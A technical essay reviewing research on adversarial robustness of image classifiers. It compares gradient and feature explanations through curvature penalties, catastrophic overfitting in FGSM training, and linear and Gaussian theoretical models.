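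They conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but two of their other attempts suggest that this is too simple. In one, they aligned edges with the saliency map, which records how strongly each pixel affects the score but not whether the effect is positive or negative. The map came to look like the image, but the signs of the underlying gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust. In the other, they tried to align the gradient of the loss, but training never succeeded.

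The edge-aligned network's robust accuracy was 21 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, even though its saliency map correlated more strongly with the edges (+0.61 versus +0.56). A saliency map that looks like the image is therefore neither enough for robustness nor a reliable measure of it.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list gradient sizes for the ordinary, penalised and adversarially trained networks, but not for the edge-aligned one. There is good reason to suspect that its gradient also shrank. The edge map is the same for every class, so the training pulls the gradients of all likely classes towards one direction. The prediction depends only on differences between class scores, and parallel gradients partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another. If the gradients for "cat" and "dog" both have length 1 and are at right angles, the gradient of the difference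 between the scores has length 1.41. If they are parallel and have lengths 1 and 1.2, it has length 0.2. The alignment term can therefore make the differences between class gradients small, even though it ignores the length of each one. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happened, and measuring the gradient of the loss in the edge-aligned network would be an easy way to start.

Even if the gradient did not shrink, the result would not contradict the whole gradient account. Robustness depends on the gradient's size relative to the correct class's lead in score, and the gradient's direction affects that ratio. Suppose the average images of two classes are 10 apart along one direction and 0.1 apart along another. To separate their average scores by 1, a linear classifier needs a weight of 0.1 if it uses the first direction and 10 if it uses the second, so its gradient is a hundred times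 smaller when it uses the first.

Gradient size alone therefore doesn't fully explain robustness. Penalising it rewards a network for using directions along which the classes are far apart, because the network can then separate them with a small gradient. Training that favours these directions from the start can make the gradient smaller relative to the network's lead without penalising its size. This is still a conjecture for the edge-aligned network, because edges mark where an image changes rather than what distinguishes one class from another.

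## What does adversarial training do that a gradient penalty does not?

A gradient penalty limits how steeply the loss rises at the clean image. Adversarial training computes the loss at the attacked image, so it also responds to any curvature in the loss between the two images. The further the attacker can move, the more the loss can curve. Consistent with this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gap between penalised and adversarially trained ImageNet transformers widened as the attack budget grew.

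### The second-order term

Adding one more term to the linear approximation of the loss gives

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta^\top H\,\delta = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j.$$

Here $g$ is the input gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The entry $H_{ij}$ is how fast the derivative with respect to pixel value $i$ changes as pixel value $j$ increases, so the Hessian measures curvature.

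Take an image with a single pixel value, where the loss has a slope of 1 and a second derivative of 200. An attacker who raises the value by $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon + 100\,\varepsilon^2$ to the loss.

| Budget | Added by the slope | Added by the curvature | Slope's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 72% |
| 4/255 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 39% |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.098 | 24% |
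| 16/255 | 0.063 | 0.394 | 14% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a penalty on the slope doesn't address about three quarters of the damage. Halving the slope would lower the total only from 0.130 to 0.114. The slope's contribution grows in proportion to the budget, while the curvature's grows with the square of the budget, so a slope penalty can work well at a small budget and badly at a large one.

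Curvature also brings the nearest adversarial example closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated by how much. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed for a wrong answer, and let $\nu > 0$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which is the curvature along the direction where the loss bends upwards most. If the second-order approximation is exact, the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network has a length of at least

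$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

This answer is exact when the input is a single pixel value and the loss curves upwards in the direction of the attack. If the loss has a slope of 1 and must rise by 0.5, the pixel has to change by 0.5 when the loss is a straight line, but only by 0.066 when its second derivative is 200.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ordinary ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained them further on adversarial examples to see how this changed curvature. A ReLU network is linear except where a unit switches on or off, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. They therefore estimated curvature by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. The extra training greatly reduced curvature on both datasets.

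The accuracies under attack changed in the same way. At 4/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. If its loss had been linear within the budget, PGD could not have done better than FGSM. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so FGSM had become almost as effective as PGD.

This does not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on linearity, because their argument is about steepness. A linear function is easier to attack when its slope is larger. Ordinary networks are steep and curved, and adversarial training reduces both their slope and their curvature.

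### Penalising the bend

Lower curvature could still be a side effect of adversarial training and not a cause of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a penalty they called CURE, which they added to the ordinary loss on clean images:

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x+hz, y) - \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big\|_2^2.$$

The loss tends to bend sharply along the direction $z$, and $h$ sets the distance between the two points. The penalty is zero if the gradient is the same at both points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. With a larger network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Reducing curvature clearly makes networks more robust, though their accuracy under attack was 4 to 7 points lower here than with adversarial training.

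CURE measures the bend over one fixed distance in one direction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched the whole budget for the point where the straight-line prediction is most wrong:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(\theta,x+\delta,y) - L(\theta,x,y) - g\cdot\delta\big|.$$

No change $\delta$ within the budget can then alter the loss by more than $|g\cdot\delta| + \gamma$. Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), penalises $\gamma$ and the predicted change $|g\cdot\delta|$ at the point the search finds. Like PGD, the search needs gradient steps, but fewer.

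Penalising $\gamma$ without the slope can be enough. Qin and colleagues derive this under some approximations, but there is a shorter argument. Moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the gradient should lower the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, with an error of at most $\gamma$. The usual classification loss cannot fall below zero, so $\varepsilon\|g\|_1 \le L + \gamma$. If the loss is small on the clean image and nearly straight around it, the slope must therefore be small too. This would explain how CURE makes networks robust without penalising the slope. Adding the slope term to LLR still helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

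Qin and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255. They used the same large network for each method, with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. One of their attacks raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest. A stronger attack tries each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any of them works. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that trades off clean accuracy against robustness.

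| Training | Clean accuracy | Highest wrong class attacked | Every wrong class attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR matched PGD training under the weaker attack and beat it by 3 points under the stronger one. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR was reported to reach 47% robust accuracy and train five times as fast as adversarial training. Of these penalties, LLR has come closest to replacing adversarial training, but it also depends on the loss farther from the input than the others do. Because $\gamma$ includes every departure from a straight line anywhere in the budget, however complicated, LLR's success does not show that slope and second derivatives are sufficient.

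### Curvature in the activation function

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function is another way to influence curvature. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how sharply that function should bend. Their simplest family is

$$\sigma_\alpha(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(1+e^{\alpha z}\big),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its second derivative is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals $\alpha/4$. They also used two related families, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha$ set to each whole number from 1 to 50.

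Robust accuracy was highest when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The best network, with a value of 7, had 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 51.69% for GELU, whose largest second derivative is reported as 0.8. The same range was best for a larger network, for CIFAR-100 (a version of the dataset with 100 classes), and for two other forms of adversarial training. Each network was trained only once, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

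Yu and colleagues explain the finding by the loss's curvature with respect to the weights, arguing that values outside the range lead training to sharper minima. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a robust network needs a loss that curves more as the image changes. They measured weight curvature in ordinarily trained networks, and it was lowest for values between 4 and 10. They also suggest that a value below 4 leaves the network too nearly linear to represent complicated functions, but this is doubtful. Since $\sigma_\alpha(z) = \sigma_1(\alpha z)/\alpha$, a layered network can reproduce the effect of any $\alpha$ by multiplying the weights and constants before each unit by $\alpha$ and dividing the weights after it by $\alpha$. Every setting can therefore represent the same functions, so the differences must come from how training finds them.

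The largest second derivative does not fully predict robustness either. ELU, another smooth activation function, has a value of 1.0, slightly closer to the best range than GELU's, but reached only 43.11%.

### How FGSM training collapses

Curvature matters most for adversarial training with FGSM, because FGSM chooses its attack by assuming that the loss is linear. FGSM training often works for a while and then fails suddenly, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked this failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

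They tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and at a random point within the budget around it. It equals 1 if the gradient has the same direction at both points and 0 if the two gradients are at right angles. Alignment was already 0.85 before training began, and for most of the run FGSM worked well, since PGD never raised the average loss to more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd pass through the data, everything changed within a single pass:

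- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.
- Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.
- Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

For example, suppose that as one pixel's value changes, the loss rises to a high peak halfway to the edge of the budget and falls back to its starting level at the edge. FGSM jumps straight to the edge, where the loss is low, so training on that point does nothing to lower the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and would find the peak. Once the loss has this kind of shape around most images, FGSM training is little more than ordinary training on slightly altered images and does nothing to restore robustness.

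With thousands of pixel values, FGSM training collapses because of the direction of the step, rather than because FGSM moves every value to the edge of its allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a version of PGD that also had to end with every value at the edge. It reached 50.64% robust accuracy, about the same as the 50.48% from ordinary PGD training. Taking several steps to decide which way to move each value was enough to prevent the collapse.

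They reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, or sets of shared weights, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, so a slight change to the image switched on many of its ReLU units and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

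### Keeping the gradient steady

Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 this raised the largest budget at which training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network ended with no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start helps because it makes the final change shorter on average, not because it is random. With a budget of 8/255, the change is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM without a random start and with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and well above the 36.35% with the full step. Such a small reduction may matter because it lowers the second-order term, which is the curvature's contribution, by nearly a quarter, while the slope's contribution falls by only an eighth.

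As a remedy, "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" proposes GradAlign, which adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the loss on FGSM images. The paper also tests replacing this penalty with CURE or a penalty on the gradient's squared ℓ2 length. The table gives accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
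|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and gradient penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, and GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255 each of the three penalties prevents the collapse, and penalising the slope works nearly as well as penalising changes in the gradient. At 16/255 the slope penalty is unreliable and its results vary widely between runs, but CURE and GradAlign, which penalise changes in the gradient, still work. This is expected if curvature causes the failure, because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the perturbation budget. Two-step PGD is also unreliable at 16/255.

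Qin and colleagues had seen a similar threshold at 8/255. $\gamma$ was around 10 in networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign barely improved robustness when they used it without FGSM images. GradAlign constrains only the gradient's direction, and the gradient of a linear classifier's loss points along the same line everywhere, however steep the classifier is. Keeping the gradient's direction steady makes FGSM an accurate attack, and training on that attack then has to reduce the slope.

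When the collapse occurs depends on more than the budget. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM kept 20.6% robust accuracy without any penalty, while FGSM with a random start collapsed after about three passes through the data. The random start had the opposite effect on CIFAR-10, where it helped, but they did not repeat the ImageNet runs.

### Patterns in the data that trigger the collapse

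High curvature explains why FGSM stops working, but not why the network becomes so curved. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the training images. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Each pattern $v(y)$ consists of broad light and dark areas with values of +1 and −1, so $\beta$ is how much the pattern shifts each pixel value. The pattern predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse.

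The result depended on the pattern's strength, $\beta$. If $\beta$ was much smaller than the budget, the network did not use the pattern and trained normally. If $\beta$ was much larger, the network could classify robustly using the pattern alone. When $\beta$ was close to the budget, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. The same happened with a larger network, with ℓ2 attacks, and with other datasets, including a 100-class version of ImageNet.

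In the combination studied most closely, the pattern has a strength of 8/255 and the attacker has a budget of 6/255, so the attacker can weaken the pattern to 2/255 but cannot reverse it. Real photographs have light and dark areas of their own in the same places, which obscure the remaining 2/255 that would otherwise be enough to identify the class. The pattern is therefore not reliable by itself under attack, and a robust network must combine it with the visible object.

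Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked which information each network used by testing it on images with the pattern for their own class, no pattern, or the pattern for another class. An ordinary network used only the pattern and was no better than chance on unaltered photographs. The PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the photograph. The FGSM-trained network did too for about eight passes through the data, then collapsed and used only the pattern.

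Curvature at first rose steeply in both adversarially trained networks. It then levelled off in the PGD-trained network but kept rising in the FGSM-trained one, where it ended 100 times as high. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that a network has to increase its curvature to combine the two kinds of information. If the curvature becomes high enough to defeat FGSM, the network can rely on the easy pattern without the harder information.

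A control experiment supports the first part of this explanation. The researchers removed from each photograph everything that overlapped with the ten patterns, then added the patterns as before. Combining the pattern with the photograph no longer helped the network. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any of the pattern strengths and budgets they had used.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary photographs. Curvature changed in the same way when they trained on the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and removing fine detail from the images prevented the collapse, raising robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%. PGD training on the simplified images gave 49.7%. At 16/255, removing fine detail did not help. They consider features the most likely cause of the collapse in general, but their experiments with added patterns prove only that features can cause it.

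Stronger attacks can also fail to detect the collapse. On the 100-class ImageNet, some collapsed networks looked robust even under PGD, and only AutoAttack revealed that they were not. The gradient masking in these networks was unintended.

### What slope and curvature leave out

Penalties recover most of the benefit of adversarial training even when the model is trained to classify only clean images. CURE reached 83% to 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the slope penalty reached 92% on the ImageNet transformer. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from bends in the loss that appear only further from the image or in directions the penalty does not measure, since LLR, which searches for these bends, closed the gap.

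Keeping the gradient steady does not always give as much robustness as training on a multi-step attack. On SVHN at 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign avoided the collapse but reached only 42.08% robust accuracy, compared with 52.08% for ten-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that longer training with GradAlign slightly reduced robust accuracy on test images, as it does with PGD. This decline, called robust overfitting, differs from the collapse because it opens a gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. Keeping the loss nearly linear around the training images did not prevent it.

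The slope and curvature of the loss also don't identify the patterns that produce them. In the experiment with added patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a simple classifier to classify the original photographs from each network's internal features. Its accuracy rose throughout PGD training. During FGSM training, it rose at the same rate until the collapse, then fell while the curvature stayed high.

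## Do the two accounts describe the same effect?

The features account is about which patterns a network relies on, and the gradient account is about how steeply its output changes with the input. In a linear classifier, the weights determine both, so the two accounts almost coincide. In a deep network, the output can also change steeply in directions unrelated to any pattern in the data, so the two accounts can describe different effects.

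### A fragile feature is a steep one

Take a linear feature $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and write $\rho = \mathbb{E}[y\, w\cdot x]$ for its usefulness. As with logistic regression, the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ on every image, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\, w\cdot(x+\delta)\Big] = \rho - \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

Goh derives this identity for any norm, with the dual norm in place of the ℓ1 norm. The gradient of $w\cdot x$ with respect to the image is $w$ itself. A useful linear feature is therefore non-robust exactly when

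$$\|\nabla_x f\|_1 > \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}.$$

At a budget of 8/255, a feature with a usefulness of 0.4 is non-robust if the ℓ1 norm of its gradient exceeds about 12.8. For a feature with a usefulness of 0.1, the threshold is about 3.2. The same condition holds approximately for a curved feature, with the gradient norm averaged over images, if the budget is small enough that curvature doesn't matter.

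The identity also applies to a classifier's whole score. With the simplest loss, $-\mathbb{E}[y\,w\cdot x]$, adversarial training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}[y\,w\cdot x] + \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

This equals the clean loss plus a gradient penalty. It also equals the negative of the score's robust usefulness, so in this case both accounts describe the same formula.

The formula applies to the combined score, not to each feature separately, and the difference matters when parts of features cancel. Goh's mixture of a useful, robust direction with a useless, fragile one counted as non-robust because its usefulness under attack was −0.50. A second mixture, with the sign of the fragile part reversed, does equally badly. When the two are added, the fragile parts cancel, so the sum contains only the robust direction and keeps a usefulness of 0.3. A gradient penalty would keep this sum, but deleting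 every non-robust feature would discard both mixtures.

### One strong input and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The remaining inputs are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs and $\eta = 0.03$. A guess based on one of them is then right only 51% of the time.

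Their average predicts the label much better. It has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01 around that mean, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Its variance over both classes is $0.03^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.001$, so scaling it to unit variance divides it by about 0.032, which makes its gradient large.

| | Strong input | Scaled average of the weak inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 95% | 99.9% |
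| Usefulness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ℓ1 norm of the gradient | 1 | 31.6 |
| Usefulness under attack, ε = 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Usefulness under attack, ε = 0.06 | 0.84 | −0.95 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.06$ the attacker can shift every weak input's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the weak inputs look exactly as they would for the other class.

Here, a gradient penalty and deleting the non-robust inputs lead to the same classifier. Let $\rho_i$ be the usefulness of input $i$. With the simple loss above and weights of a fixed ℓ2 length, the best weight on each input is proportional to $\rho_i - \varepsilon$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Without a penalty, the weights on the strong input and each weak input are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.03, and the weak inputs together contribute about eleven times as much to the average score as the strong one. At $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the weak inputs' weights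 are zero. An input's usefulness under attack is also $\rho_i - \varepsilon$, so deleting every input for which this is negative would likewise leave only the strong input.

Deletion and the penalty match less closely at smaller budgets, because the penalty reduces weights gradually while deletion removes a feature entirely or not at all. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, deletion removes nothing, but the penalty cuts each weak input's weight to about a third relative to the strong one.

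Tsipras and colleagues prove the result for a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w\cdot x)$ and a penalty on squared weights. The attack adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ inside the maximum, so a weak input with a positive weight $w_i$ changes the expression there by $w_i(\varepsilon - \eta)$ on average. Once the budget $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\eta$, that input adds only loss and noise, and its best weight is zero. The published proof uses a budget of at least $2\eta$. They also show that if $\eta$ is at least 0.04, slightly larger than in the example, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% on both, for any budget from $2\eta$ up to 1.

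No other training method could avoid this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of $d$ on clean data has robust accuracy of at most $19d$ at a budget of $2\eta$ or more. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. The attack makes an example's weak inputs indicate the other class. If its strong input is right, the attacked example is then indistinguishable from a clean example of the other class whose strong input is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to rely on the weak inputs to classify those clean examples correctly, so it misclassifies the attacked one.

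They looked for the same threshold in real images with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, and some of those correlations may have been accidents of the training set. Adversarial training put no weight on pixels whose correlation was below a certain level. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did, so in this case selecting the features was enough to provide the robustness.

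The example also shows why many networks can share the same steep directions. Two classifiers trained on separate samples both learn to add up the weak inputs, so an attack that shifts those inputs fools both.

### Two Gaussian classes

Most features are neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. Ilyas and colleagues therefore studied two Gaussian classes with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the data's spread in each direction. A learner that fits these quantities by maximum likelihood classifies an image $x$ by the sign of $x\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the axes line up with the directions of spread, the weight on direction $i$ is $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance in that direction, so directions in which the data vary little get large weights.

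Their first theorem measures how much this exposes the ordinary classifier to an attacker who pays a penalty of strength $C$ for larger changes. The attack raises the average loss in proportion to

$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

With $C = 200$ and variances of 1 and 0.01, the wide direction contributes 0.01 to the sum and the narrow one contributes 3. Splitting the same total variance equally between the two directions would reduce the sum to 0.04.

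The second theorem shows that the learner still fits the correct mean under attack, but the covariance it fits, $\Sigma_r$, is a blend of $\Sigma$ and the identity matrix $I$. In a single direction, the earlier formula for the learned variance simplifies to $\sigma_r - \sigma = 1/(\lambda\sigma_r)$, where $1/\lambda$ grows with the attack budget. The attack therefore increases the learned standard deviation most in the directions where the true standard deviation $\sigma$ is smallest.

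The gradient of the score is $\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu$, so a larger learned variance means a flatter score. An explicit gradient penalty has a similar effect. The ordinary weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ maximise $w\cdot\mu - \frac12 w^\top\Sigma w$. Subtracting $\frac{c}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, a penalty on the squared gradient, changes the solution to $(\Sigma + cI)^{-1}\mu$, the same weights as if every variance were larger by $c$. The table compares the two with $1/\lambda$ and $c$ both equal to 0.1.

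| | Wide direction | Narrow direction |
|---|---|---|
| True variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance learned under attack | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Effective variance with a gradient penalty | 1.10 | 0.11 |

Both methods leave the weight on the wide direction almost unchanged and cut the weight on the narrow one by a factor of more than 10. We can describe this cut either as reduced reliance on a useful but fragile feature or as a smaller gradient in the direction where the score was steepest.

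A third theorem proves a linear counterpart of the image-like gradients of robust networks. In the worst case over $\mu$, the robust classifier's gradient lies closer than the standard classifier's to the line joining the two class means. With the variances in the table, the largest possible angle between the gradient and this line is 79° for the standard classifier and 53° for the robust one.

The theorem on learned covariance depends on several assumptions:

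- The classes are Gaussian, with opposite means and the same covariance.
- The attacker has an ℓ2 budget below a threshold that depends on the covariance.
- The change to an image is a linear function of its distance from the class mean, and only the average squared length of the change is fixed. This matches a strict budget ever more closely as the number of dimensions grows.
- The attacker tries to make the image improbable for its own class, and does not aim directly at a classification error.

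The last assumption limits the result most. The worst change under this loss pushes an image further from its own class mean, in the directions where it already deviates. An attacker who wants a wrong label would push the image towards the other class. The theorem explains why a robust learner relies less on narrow directions, but it is only a loose model of the attacks on image classifiers.

### Lost features or too much smoothing?

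Deep networks also lose clean accuracy under adversarial training, and each account explains the loss differently. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that clean accuracy fell from 92.2% after ordinary training to 89.6% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. At 8/255, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, instead of attacked images alone, raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points.

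On the features account, adversarial training lowers accuracy because the network can no longer use fragile patterns that do predict the label, like the weak inputs above. On the gradient account, it lowers accuracy because it is a regulariser, and too much regularisation makes any model less accurate. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, split the training objective, to first order, into one term that places the decision boundary and another that smooths the function around it. They split TRADES, the variant that weights accuracy and smoothness separately, in a similar way. With two classes, putting all the weight on smoothness leads in the limit to a classifier that gives every image the same answer.

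Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduces it as the training set grows. This fits both explanations too. Regularisation typically helps most when there is little data, and a network trained on few examples cannot learn faint patterns reliably, so it loses little by ignoring them.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.21, or 54 brightness levels, while attacks at the usual budget can bring two images at most 16 levels closer together. The classes in MNIST were also too far apart for attacks to make them overlap, as were those in SVHN and restricted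 ImageNet after the researchers removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a simple classifier is both accurate and robust. It measures the distance from the image to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. The classifier's scores also change slowly, because moving an image cannot change its distance to a class by more than the size of the move. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the data itself. They point out that the classes in the example by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because normal distributions have no outer limit.

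But measuring a finite set of images can't establish this. If we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution with 10,000 weak inputs, any two of them will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one input, which is over 60 times the budget of 0.06. By this measure the examples are far better separated than CIFAR-10, yet a classifier with 99% accuracy on the distribution still cannot exceed 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements guarantee nothing about the full distribution. The measurements do rule out the crudest explanation, that attacked photographs of different classes in these datasets overlap.

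Proving that a robust and accurate classifier exists would not contradict the features account. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. Ordinary training finds a classifier that is accurate but fragile.

We can learn more about the cause from the experiments by Yang and colleagues. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under 10-step PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Steepness is the largest ratio of change in the network's outputs to change in the image that an attack could find within the budget, averaged over test images.

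| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.9% | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

A network that is too smooth to separate the classes should also fail on its training images. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of them correctly, and about 93% under attack, but it performed much worse on new images. Simple over-smoothing does not explain that difference, although it could account for part of the result with the gradient penalty.

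Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. If adversarial training already regularised too much, adding dropout should have made the results worse. On SVHN, however, dropout improved adversarial training's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. With TRADES at a middle setting, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES less, and it raised adversarial training's clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

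The penalised and adversarially trained networks were about equally steep, but the adversarially trained one was twice as robust. This doesn't refute the gradient account, because robustness depends on steepness relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes, which the table doesn't give. The penalty's weak result also predates the 2024 finding that it works much better with smooth activation functions. Yang and colleagues were not trying to get the best performance from each method, and their 22.1% for the local linearity regulariser is far below the 52.8% its inventors reported.

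More training data has since reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in April 2026, trained partly on synthetic images, has a clean accuracy 14 points above the 2018 figure at the same limit on perturbation size. Most of the accuracy lost in 2018 evidently did not depend on patterns that only a fragile network could use. The remaining loss is hard to measure, because an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same synthetic images might also do better than the usual 95% or so.

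Progress on other datasets is slower. On CIFAR-100, the leading entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, despite using 50 million synthetic training images. On ImageNet, where the average drop was 8.5 points, Bunzel notes that 29 of the 30 robust networks used no extra training data, so the leaderboard can't show whether more data would help there too. Researchers still treat the trade-off as an open problem. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own remedy with nine others on CIFAR-100 and reports that its own has the highest average of clean and robust accuracy.

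### Which observations favour features?

Most of the well-known observations about adversarial examples were available by 2023, and several of them fit either account, including the image-like gradients of robust networks. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, which could be because the networks learned the same fragile patterns or because training on the same task gave them the same faults. The loss of clean accuracy does not decide between the accounts either, for the reasons above.

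Other observations favour the useful-features account. The best evidence is the fixed-target experiment on relabelled images, where Goh found that leaking robust features explain almost none of the result. Fragile features can also be calculated from a kernel and the training images alone, but this is only weak evidence, because a given network may not use a feature that exists in the data.

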